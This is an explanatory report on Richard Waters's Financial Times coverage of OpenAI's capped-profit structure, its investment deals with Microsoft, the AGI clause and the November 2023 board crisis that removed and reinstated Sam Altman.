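# Richard Waters's Financial Times coverage of OpenAI's structure and its partnership with Microsoft

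## Waters, OpenAI's capped-profit structure and the 2019 Microsoft deal

Richard Waters is a business journalist who ran the San Francisco bureau of the Financial Times (FT) from 2002 to 2024. His beat included OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a charity that would develop artificial intelligence for the public good. Less than four years later, it had a for-profit arm and a promise of $1bn from Microsoft. A boardroom crisis and a legal overhaul followed. Waters covered OpenAI as a business story, which proved useful because much of the argument about the company has been about who pays for the research and who controls the result.

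His background is in financial journalism. According to the Computer History Museum's undated profile, *Richard Waters*, his early posts at the FT in London included accountancy and taxation correspondent, securities industry correspondent and editor of international capital markets. He then spent nine years in New York, where he reported on Wall Street, ran the bureau and became the paper's first information industries editor. He shared a press award in 1992 for coverage of the BCCI banking scandal and won another in 2004 for his reporting on Google's flotation.

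*FT expands its San Francisco operation* (Roush, 2024) reported that Stephen Morris replaced Waters as bureau chief in March 2024. Waters took the new post of technology writer-at-large, writing analyses and columns on the big trends in the industry. In the same round of appointments, Cristina Criddle was assigned to cover West Coast AI start-ups as part of a global AI team led by Madhumita Murgia in London. Several people therefore cover OpenAI for the FT, and a judgement in the paper is not necessarily Waters's.

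Some of Waters's work on AI is easy to identify. *Computational Power and AI* (Myers West and Vipra, 2023) cites a September 2023 article under his name in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, called for the US to use its lead in chips to enforce standards on AI developers. It is much harder to establish which articles Waters wrote in 2019, when OpenAI took on investors and then Microsoft.

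### A charity that needed billions

OpenAI's founders, among them Elon Musk and Sam Altman, wanted to prevent any single corporation from controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means, roughly, a system that can do the wide range of things people can do, rather than only play chess or recognise faces. A nonprofit seemed suitable because it had no shareholders to satisfy.

OpenAI also had no easy way to raise money. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, described the original organisation as having a $1bn endowment from wealthy backers. That probably overstates the money it had, because an unsigned article, *Non-profit motives*, reports OpenAI's later claim that only about $130m of the $1bn pledge arrived. Meanwhile, its costs were rising. OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9m in 2016, and Kahn cites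 an estimate that computing for a single project, a team of programs that played the video game Dota 2, cost millions of dollars. OpenAI had to pay market rates for server time, while Google and other rivals did not because they owned large cloud businesses.

Musk, the biggest early donor, left the board in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that Tesla's growing interest in AI gave him a conflict of interest. Years later, while fighting Musk in court, OpenAI published a timeline in which he demanded majority equity and absolute control of a planned for-profit company in autumn 2017, the others refused, and in December 2018 he told them to raise billions of dollars a year immediately "or forget it". This account comes from Musk's opponent in a lawsuit, but it suggests that the founders were arguing about a for-profit company well over a year before they announced one.

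On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers, and that no existing legal structure let it raise that kind of money while keeping its mission first (OpenAI, 2019). It therefore created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that took over most of the staff (around 100 people) and could sell stakes to investors. The original charity continued to exist, and its board controlled the partnership. This makes the headline of Nonprofit Quarterly's *Human-Centered Open AI Gives Up Nonprofit Status* (2019), which credits an FT report of the same day, slightly wrong.

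Several rules were supposed to make that control real:

- The partnership's main legal duty was to OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that this duty came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake.
- Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time.
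- Where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, only directors without a stake could vote. OpenAI specifically included decisions about paying investors and employees.

In March 2019 the board consisted of three employees (Altman, Sutskever and the chairman, Greg Brockman) and five outsiders. One outsider was Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, whose charitable foundation was among the first investors. The second and third rules therefore applied from the start, and their effectiveness depended on directors being willing to enforce them against people they worked with.

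### How the cap worked

OpenAI called the arrangement "capped profit". An investor received a share of the profits until the total reached a fixed multiple of the original investment, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

Returns for the first round of investors were capped at 100 times their investment. A fund that put in $10m could receive at most $1bn. If its stake earned $4bn, the fund would get $1bn and the nonprofit would get the other $3bn. If the stake earned $600m, the fund would keep all of it.

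The obvious complaint, based on that second case, is that a hundredfold return is a spectacular result for any investor, so a cap at that level matters only if the company becomes one of the most valuable in history. TechCrunch made this point on the day, suggesting that a multiple of 10 or 20 might have achieved many of the same goals (in the example, a ceiling of $100m or $200m). OpenAI answered that early investors were taking a very large risk, and that AGI, if it came, would be worth orders of magnitude more than the company owed them. This is coherent, but it depends heavily on AGI arriving. If OpenAI became merely a very successful software company, most of the profit on those first stakes would go to investors in the ordinary way.

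The multiple also varied, because OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor in advance and expected to set lower ones in later rounds. *Non-profit motives* also describes a later rule change under which the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If that compounds, the cap doubles in about four years. The restructuring of October 2025 ended the caps by replacing capped interests with ordinary shares, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains.

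The cap on Microsoft's return from the 2019 deal has not been made public. When Kahn asked about it that July, OpenAI told him that Microsoft was not part of the first round and declined to disclose the figure. The first-round cap of 100 times therefore doesn't show that Microsoft stood to make $100bn on its $1bn. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes Microsoft planning documents from early 2023, later disclosed in court, that set a target of $92bn against about $13bn invested by then, or roughly seven times the money. But that target covers several investments together, so it doesn't show what cap Microsoft agreed to in 2019.

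### The July 2019 deal

Microsoft's investment followed on 22 July 2019, four months after the new structure. The two companies each published an announcement, and the terms they made public were short:

| Term | What the companies announced |
|---|---|
| Money | Microsoft invests $1bn in OpenAI |
| Computing | Microsoft becomes OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI moves its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform |
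| Joint work | The two companies build new AI supercomputing technology for Azure |
| Commercial rights | Microsoft becomes OpenAI's "preferred partner" for bringing technology to market |

The headline of Microsoft's press release (Microsoft, 2019) described the computing partnership as "exclusive", but both companies used the weaker word "preferred" for commercial rights. Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology, and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. He also said that Microsoft held a significant minority stake in the for-profit company and had not yet used its right to a seat on the nonprofit's board.

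That seat raises an awkward question about the rules from March, which OpenAI had described as binding directors who held a financial stake. Neither company made clear in its announcement whether the rules would have bound a director who owned nothing personally but whom a large investor had appointed.

The deal also marked a change of plan. In March OpenAI had said it would concentrate on developing technology rather than commercial products, and hoped to work out how to make a return only once it had created safe AGI. By July it needed income sooner. OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead. The $1bn was not going to last, and in October Fortune's *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (2019) used United Way, a charity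 that raises $4.6bn every year, as its yardstick.

### What the AGI clause was for

The phrase "pre-AGI" was the public sign of what people came to call the AGI clause, which let Microsoft have commercial rights to what OpenAI built on the way to AGI, but not to AGI itself.

The cap limited how much money investors could take out, but it did not stop a large investor from controlling the technology. A company with a licence to AGI could gain enormously from using it in its own business without receiving any money that counted towards its cap. The AGI clause prevented this. Together, the two terms meant that Microsoft would help pay for the research, earn a limited return, and then stand aside when the technology became most valuable and most dangerous. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the finance columnist Matt Levine, who in 2023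 imagined this working exactly as drafted. In his story, the board writes the investors a cheque for their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to running OpenAI for the benefit of humanity.

According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, which describes the arrangement as it stood in September 2025, the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, and that decision would end Microsoft's existing licences. On paper, directors with no duty to investors could therefore cancel the commercial rights of the company's largest backer by making a finding of fact.

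The weak point was the definition of AGI, which OpenAI's Charter describes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the July 2019 announcement, Brockman described it instead as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one person. A system might meet Brockman's description by excelling at physics, law and medicine, and still not meet the Charter's because it can't do most of the jobs people are paid for. Neither definition includes a way to measure AGI, and as Willison points out, a contract that depends on AGI needs something more concrete.

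The companies eventually agreed on a financial definition of AGI. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement, under which AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100bn in all. This nearly reversed the purpose of the 2019 clause, which was to keep AGI away from investors regardless of what they had earned. Under the 2023 definition, the clause could take effect only once OpenAI had technology capable of earning enough to pay them in full. The clause appears to have lapsed in April 2026.

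### How the Financial Times covered the deal

Two FT articles from the summer of 2019 are attributed to Waters here from memory: "Microsoft invests $1bn in OpenAI effort to replicate human brain", from July, and "The billion-dollar bet to reach human-level AI", from August. No copy of the August article or work citing it has been found, so it can't be used as evidence of his views.

The July article survives in syndication. The Irish Times' *Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain* carries an FT copyright line but no reporter's name. An Armenian news site, PanARMENIAN.Net, posted the opening paragraphs the next day, also without a byline, as *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI effort to replicate human brain* (2019), almost exactly the remembered headline. Waters ran the FT's San Francisco bureau at the time and may well have written the article, but until that is confirmed,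 its judgements should be attributed to the Financial Times.

From the start, the FT paid attention to who would control OpenAI. It contrasted the deal with Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, writing that Microsoft was supplying cash and computers but OpenAI would keep it more at arm's length. OpenAI's board would go on making all decisions about the research agenda and the use of the work, and Microsoft, according to OpenAI, could appoint only one director. The FT was less precise about the commercial terms, writing that Microsoft would get the "first shot" at commercialising early results. "Early results" is a fair gloss on "pre-AGI technologies", but readers would not have learned from it that Microsoft's rights had an end point. The version in The Irish Times doesn't mention the profit cap either.

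The FT was more sceptical about the science. Brockman told it that OpenAI was testing an old hypothesis, that a neural network close to the size of the human brain could be trained to become an AGI. He said OpenAI was about "five orders of magnitude" away from building one, which the FT explained as a computer 100,000 times more powerful than those of the day. It also quoted a sceptic, Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, who expected any group with a single view of how cognition works to fail. Quoting him was reasonable in 2019, when OpenAI's best-known results were a robot hand, a game-playing system and a program that wrote plausible paragraphs. Progress since then has supported Brockman's bet on scale much more than Hammond's prediction.

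The article's most telling observation is that much of the money OpenAI had raised would go back to Microsoft as payment for access to its machines. The FT drew this conclusion itself after OpenAI told the paper that its systems needed a lot of capital for computing power. Kahn was more cautious that week, writing that some of the $1bn might return as cloud purchases. Either way, Microsoft was acquiring both a stake in OpenAI and a large customer for Azure with the same money. OpenAI's board had kept the legal right to decide everything about its research, but had agreed to run that research on one supplier's computers.

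## The November 2023 board crisis and the conflict between safety and profit

OpenAI's directors used that legal power on Friday 17 November 2023 to fire Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back. ChatGPT was not quite a year old, and Microsoft had committed $13bn to the company.

Four of the six directors voted Altman out: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Helen Toner, who worked at a security and technology research centre; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. In public they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman from the board.

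Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, ran the company for two days before the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. On Sunday, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. On Monday, the FT reported that 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reversed Altman's dismissal and resigned.

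On Tuesday the directors gave in, and Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board.

### The "rift" essay

In *OpenAI and the rift at the heart of Silicon Valley*, Waters and Thornhill (2023) used the crisis to ask whether a company can pursue safe AI and large profits at once. They wrote within days of Altman's return, before OpenAI had explained what went wrong. One online copy of the essay has no byline, but the audio service Curio credits it to Richard Waters and John Thornhill.

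Waters and Thornhill began with a contradiction in Altman, who had spent the year touring the world to promote AI while warning that the systems OpenAI hoped to build might lead to human extinction. They connected this to two sets of beliefs in Silicon Valley. One was the region's usual optimism that a disruptive idea can take over the world with enough venture capital and ambition behind it. Altman had seen this work as head of Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains start-ups.

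The other was longtermism, the view that people making decisions today must consider the interests of generations far in the future. It is an offshoot of effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to do the most good they can. Longtermists want to reduce the risk that a disaster will prevent future generations from being born, and AI that escapes human control has become one of their main worries.

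Waters and Thornhill argued that the need for capital brought these two ways of thinking into conflict inside OpenAI, which relied on Microsoft's money to build ever-larger language models but still answered to its nonprofit board. Two of the directors who fired Altman, Toner and McCauley, had connections to effective altruism. Toner had recently co-written a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT without "detailed safety testing". According to the paper, excitement over the chatbot had led Google and others to speed up or get around their safety reviews.

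Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the harshest verdict in the essay. He said OpenAI's founders had seen that the commercial impulse could end in disaster, and "now they've succumbed to the commercial impulse themselves". Waters and Thornhill were milder, writing that OpenAI seemed to have failed to deal with its success. Russell later appeared as an expert witness for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*, OpenAI's lawyers established that he was not directly evaluating the company's corporate structure or safety policies.

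### Did a dispute about safety cause the firing?

Waters and Thornhill reported that the directors had given no immediate cause for removing Altman beyond the complaint about his candour, and then wrote that tension had been building between his ambitions and a mission to put safety first. A reader could easily take that tension as the reason for his removal, though they didn't quite say so.

Other journalists made a similar connection. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) traced the conflict to disagreements over how fast Altman was commercialising AI. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* presented the crisis as part of a wider divide in Silicon Valley over AI's dangers.

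Early accounts conflicted on whether safety concerns led to Altman's removal. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that Sutskever told staff the removal was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". Some of them took this as a hint that development was going too fast. But that Saturday, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the decision had nothing to do with the company's safety practices and blamed a breakdown in communication. The essay does not mention Lightcap's message.

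OpenAI's new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the firing arose from a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. They also found that the directors had the discretion to fire him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had acted without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

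The review is the strongest evidence against the safety explanation, but OpenAI published only a summary of it. Fortune (2024) noted that the summary did little more than absolve the board. Taylor and Summers, who led the committee that commissioned the review, had also joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

The directors gave fuller accounts in spring 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, which he lost. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. A longer quotation in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* also mentions complaints from two of his senior managers and "his manipulation of board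 processes". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". In court, Altman denied being dishonest.

Safety does not appear as a separate item on Toner's list, but several of the alleged falsehoods were about safety reviews:

- Murati said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, as Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reported.
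- Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This comes from the journalist Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

Waters and Thornhill used Toner's paper as evidence of a disagreement about safety. In the testimony reported in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, however, McCauley's complaint was that Altman had lied to another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

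The directors most likely fired Altman because they did not trust him, and OpenAI's mission probably made this more serious than it would have been at an ordinary company. They were supposed to judge whether powerful AI was being developed for everyone's benefit, and they depended on him for much of what they knew. McCauley said the structure required the company's leaders to keep the board informed. She also said doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". The conflict between safety and profit therefore helps explain why candour mattered so much, but there is much less evidence that a particular dispute over safety triggered the vote.

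The directors' case also had weaknesses. Sutskever had set it out in a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and that he had not checked her claims with several of the people involved. Asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, he said he didn't know. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, yet he described the process as rushed.

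Murati testified against Altman, although she had wanted him to stay. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that the company would fall apart.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the jury that he never got "a specific answer" about why the board had acted. The Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI* (byline unconfirmed) quotes him calling the affair "amateur city". He agreed that a lack of candour would be grounds for firing a chief executive. GeekWire reported that when Musk's lawyer asked why none of the new directors he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem.

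Nadella's testimony is good evidence that the directors explained themselves badly, but weaker evidence of their motives, because he said they never gave him their specific reasons and because Microsoft was a defendant in the case.

### Power on paper

Waters and Thornhill's explanation of why the directors lost was better supported. The two wrote that if the directors thought they had the final say over OpenAI's technology, "they seem to have been mistaken". They described Microsoft's work to get Altman reinstated as an example of the outside influence that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist.

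The best-known version of this point came from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped to shape effective altruism. "On paper, the board had the power," he told Waters and Thornhill, but in reality a great deal of it seemed to lie with Altman personally, the employees and Microsoft. Ord sat on an advisory board with Toner and McCauley, a connection they disclosed, so he was not a neutral observer. But Altman has said much the same. At the trial, California Insider reported, lawyers raised a podcast interview in which Altman said the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure. He added in court that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors.

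"On paper" is slightly too strong, because the directors removed the chief executive of the world's leading AI company against the wishes of its largest investor. They could act, and briefly did, in ways that threatened the company's existence, as Lawfare points out, but they couldn't keep the staff afterwards.

Toner seems to have been willing to accept that. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled executives warning the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner answering that it would be consistent. Her answer makes sense for a charity whose duty is to humanity and not to its own survival, but Sutskever disagreed. He later testified that he had signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to save the company.

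Microsoft made the threat to leave believable. According to internal documents described by California Insider, by Saturday 18 November Nadella had lawyers preparing paperwork for a new company to house Altman's team. Three days later, Altman and Microsoft executives were discussing possible OpenAI directors by text message. Nadella admitted in court that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March. When Altman proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, he asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?"

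Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. People Matters reported that he also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, although McCauley had said that Nadella seemed interested in restoring the old leadership. Microsoft had no formal role in OpenAI's governance at the time, so the board was legally free to ignore him, but this would have been hard when it risked losing nearly all of OpenAI's staff to Microsoft.

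*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, offers a theory of why this happened. It takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the tendency of public companies to abandon their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a responsible company and make it more profitable by letting it pollute. Each small shareholder knows that a single vote will hardly affect the result, so even those who dislike pollution may sell. Directors who want to avoid a takeover then adopt the polluting strategy themselves.

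OpenAI had no scattered public shareholders, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that it had guarded against the wrong people. It gave large stakes in future profits to "superstakeholders", the chapter's term for groups the company could not do without. Employees supplied scarce skills, and Microsoft supplied the computers. An ordinary shareholder who disliked the firing could only complain or sell, but these two groups could shut the company down.

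Employees had a lot of money at stake. After Altman was fired, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the equity at zero. In February 2024, three months after his return, employees could sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80bn, up from $29bn the year before.

The chapter presents its account of the staff's motives as speculative, and money was not their only motive. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed the letter because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought was even less likely to put safety first. The theory is better at explaining why the threat worked than why each person made it.

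### OpenAI's fault or the industry's?

The central question of Waters and Thornhill's essay was whether the crisis came from a flaw in OpenAI's design, and so meant little for other companies, or offered "a glimpse into a wider rift in the industry".

The Financial Times compared OpenAI with two rivals. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2020 over its commitment to safety, had taken minority investments from Google and Amazon but let an independent trust appoint some of its directors. DeepMind's founders had fought for more independence inside Google to guarantee that their research would be used for good. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI research operations, although Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, led the combined unit.

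The comparison is brief, and neither company had faced a test like OpenAI's. But the conventional takeover of DeepMind had led to a similar struggle over control, which suggests that the problem was not unique to OpenAI's unusual structure.

The Harvard chapter reports that Anthropic's trust was due to elect three of the company's five directors once the company had passed a fundraising threshold, or in May 2027 at the latest. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose one another. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company and some large, long-standing shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms. The chapter argues that shareholders are unlikely ever to sue trustees for allowing unsafe but profitable work. It also argues that the trust, like OpenAI's nonprofit board, offers little protection against employees and suppliers who own equity.

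The essay did not report Anthropic's part in the crisis. Sutskever testified that OpenAI's directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders that weekend about a proposal to merge the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. He opposed the idea, and the talks ended quickly over practical obstacles. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, which Toner has publicly disputed, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

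Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a prominent supporter of effective altruism, told Waters and Thornhill that he still favoured "thoughtful governance structures", but that the crisis had shown they were "less robust than one would hope". He wanted stronger domestic and international regulation. Ord thought companies like OpenAI had to answer to something besides profit, because he didn't see governments doing anything. Russell thought money was only part of the problem, since the sense of power from transforming the future is also hard to resist.

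The essay's opposing voices rejected the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had called it "preposterous" and told the FT that machines smarter than people would do our bidding and remain under our control. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had compared people who warn of extinction to a millenarian cult. If LeCun and Andreessen are right, a board that slows a company for the sake of safety does harm for no reason. But neither man's quoted remarks were about the firing, and Andreessen had written his in June. The essay therefore contains a debate about whether AI is dangerous, but no real defence of what Altman, Microsoft or the staff did that week.

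Waters and Thornhill leaned towards the wider rift, as their title suggests, but did not settle the question. They ended by saying that how OpenAI resolved the crisis might help show how well its competitors would handle the same conflict.

The Harvard chapter goes further and predicts that both OpenAI and Anthropic will drift towards profit. One safeguard it considers is tying employees' shares to safety targets, but some harms might appear only decades after the shares had paid out. Another is a bond that a company must repay only if it misses its social goals. That would let a start-up pay its staff in cash instead of equity, if enough investors would lend on those terms. OpenAI has justified its move to a for-profit structure by saying that donations and capped profits cannot cover the cost of developing AGI.

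## Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI

Microsoft made by far its largest commitment to OpenAI ten months before the firing. The companies announced the investment on 23 January 2023 without giving the amount. Bass (2023), in *It’s raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI*, put it at $10bn over several years, citing a person familiar with the discussions. Microsoft had already invested $1bn in 2019 and, according to Fortune (2023), "quietly" added $2bn in 2021. The three investments add up to the $13bn cited in most later accounts.

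Microsoft provided much of the $10bn as cloud computing rather than cash. Two people told Bass that a large part of the value would come as computing power on Azure, and Goldman (2024), in *Are Microsoft and OpenAI becoming full-on frenemies?*, described the investment similarly. Neither gave an exact share. If Microsoft valued the computing at the prices it charged other customers, the deal cost it less than $10bn. OpenAI could use that part of the investment only with Microsoft.

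In return, Microsoft could build OpenAI's models into its own products. It was already using them in Copilot, its programming assistant, and planned to add them to Bing, Office, Teams and its security software. It could also sell access to the models through Azure. Holmes and McLaughlin pointed out in The Information that this made Microsoft a rival to OpenAI, which sold the same models directly at the same price while running on Azure "rent free".

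### How Microsoft would get its money back

A person familiar with the deal told Bass that Microsoft would receive nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until its investment was repaid, up to a cap.

The example below shows the order of payments. It follows the reported terms but rounds Microsoft's share up to half and counts only the $10bn. The $30bn cap is invented because neither company has published the real one. The example also assumes that Microsoft keeps the same share after recovering its investment, which Bass's source did not specify.

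| OpenAI's total profit so far | Microsoft has received | Everyone else has received | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $5bn | $5bn | Microsoft has recovered half its investment |
| $20bn | $10bn | $10bn | Microsoft has recovered all of it |
| $60bn | $30bn | $30bn | Microsoft reaches its cap |
| $100bn | $30bn | $70bn | Microsoft receives nothing more |

"Everyone else" means employees and other investors, who had caps of their own, and then the nonprofit.

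The real cap was probably much higher, given that Microsoft's planners were aiming for a return of $92bn at about this time. With Microsoft taking half the profits, OpenAI would have had to earn $184bn in profit to pay it that much. A New York Times report from October 2024, republished by Business Standard as *Microsoft-OpenAI ties shows signs of fraying due to concerns over stability*, said OpenAI expected to lose $5bn that year. While OpenAI had no profits to share, Microsoft's return came from the technology and the business it brought to Azure.

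Bradshaw and colleagues (2023), rather than Waters, wrote the FT's fullest early account of the terms, *How Microsoft’s multibillion-dollar alliance with OpenAI really works*. The article began with a small change to OpenAI's website. After British competition officials said they were preparing to investigate the alliance, OpenAI changed its description of Microsoft from "minority owner" to "minority economic interest". OpenAI told the FT that the underlying agreement had not changed.

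Bradshaw and colleagues explained that Microsoft was entitled to up to 49% of the profit of one OpenAI subsidiary. Earlier reports had suggested that it might end up with 49% of OpenAI itself. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI's other backers held conventional shares. A holding company belonging to employees and other investors owned most of the subsidiary, and the charity controlled the holding company. Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, except for any AGI.

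Microsoft made the same distinction in its basic answer to regulators who asked about the deal, according to Bass and Nylen (2023) in *Microsoft says it’s not an OpenAI shareholder*. The answer seems to have been accurate, but it doesn't settle whether Microsoft had influence. One person told Bradshaw and colleagues that some OpenAI executives had felt pressure from Microsoft to commercialise faster. A company can apply that sort of pressure without owning shares, particularly if it supplies all the computers.

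### The threat to Microsoft

The FT's main article on Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI appeared in the week of Altman's return. Today in the Markets carries the full text as *How Microsoft’s reliance on OpenAI became a threat*, and OODA Loop carries the opening as *OpenAI turmoil exposes threat to Microsoft’s investment*. Neither gives a byline. Waters regularly covers this subject, but his authorship is unconfirmed, so this report attributes the article's judgements to the Financial Times.

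The FT argued that each company had something the other could not easily replace. Microsoft needed OpenAI's language models for its newest services, and OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and its cloud to run those models. Nadella had said in an FT interview earlier in 2023 that the two had developed a "mutual dependence". The article quotes only those two words from the interview, but they are a useful concession from the chief executive of the much larger company. This dependence also helps explain why he acted so fast when OpenAI's board fired Altman.

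On an earnings call, Nadella had presented the same dependence as an advantage, saying that Microsoft got "very, very high leverage of the one model". Using one family of models in many products let Microsoft spread the cost of adapting its hardware to them. The FT reported that adapting the hardware had helped to drive down costs and let OpenAI cut its prices faster than its rivals. But trouble at OpenAI can affect all of those products at once.

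According to the FT, the crisis had already done some damage. Microsoft had only recently stepped up its efforts to sell its AI services, and Jason Wong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said "that momentum has been broken". He expected many customers to hesitate and ask whether they were buying into hype. But Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, didn't think a great deal had changed, because there was "too much at stake for everyone not to get along".

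Microsoft had some protection. Nadella assured customers that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology was secure, and a person familiar with the relationship told the FT that Microsoft would not pay some of the $13bn until OpenAI met future commitments. Microsoft had also offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, which some observers thought would let it acquire most of OpenAI's talent without paying for the company.

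The FT was sceptical about that plan, for good reasons. OpenAI's staff would have been expensive, and Microsoft would have had to absorb a research group with a very different culture. Under the existing deal, Microsoft got many of the benefits of OpenAI's work without owning the company.

Hiring Altman's team might also have drawn in regulators. An unnamed Google executive told the FT that regulators should be concerned, because former OpenAI staff might rebuild their models inside Microsoft and leave Azure with exclusive access to them. Google competes with Microsoft in AI and cloud computing, so the executive had an interest in saying this, but the concern was plausible. In February 2023 William Kovacic, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had told the FT that the agency planned to focus on investments by big technology companies in AI start-ups. A person familiar with OpenAI's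 workings later told Bradshaw and colleagues that Microsoft's licence covered much of the technology Altman's team would have needed, so they could have continued their work at a competitor.

The FT's most important point was that Microsoft had committed $13bn to OpenAI without a direct say in how it was run. The "hasty pact" that restored Altman had not fixed this, because a nonprofit board still controlled the for-profit business. Microsoft was left hoping for changes that would make OpenAI more stable.

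Others thought Microsoft had done well out of the affair. During the crisis, Kahn (2023) wrote in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* that Nadella held the "trump cards", although some had faulted him for depending so heavily on OpenAI without securing a board seat. Three days later, Meyer (2023) gave a favourable verdict in the headline *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*.

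These views can be reconciled. Microsoft had enough influence to help reverse the firing and shape the new board, but Bradshaw and colleagues reported that the old board gave it no warning. Learning of such an important decision only after it was made put Microsoft in a weak position, even if it was good at dealing with the consequences. Microsoft wanted more visibility into OpenAI, but one person told Bradshaw and colleagues that everyone realised a full board seat would be a "non-starter". It settled for a non-voting observer.

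The crisis also seems to have made Nadella more cautious about funding OpenAI. In the autumn of 2023, Altman had asked him to invest billions more. Four people familiar with the talks told the New York Times that Nadella was willing at first but reconsidered after Altman was fired. OpenAI kept asking for money and computing power over the next few months, but Microsoft refused. This supports the FT's view that the episode had done lasting harm, despite Thill's reassurance.

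### Did the dependence fade?

The FT predicted that Microsoft would need OpenAI less over time, and gave several reasons. Customers had started to ask for a choice of models, so Microsoft had joined Google and Amazon in offering other companies' models. Wong argued that much of the value of Microsoft's Copilot assistants came from its own software, which made customers less concerned about the underlying model. Microsoft's researchers, who had lost the race to build large language models, seemed well placed to build small ones for particular tasks. That week they had released Orca 2, a pair of models that Microsoft said could outperform rivals five to ten times their size.

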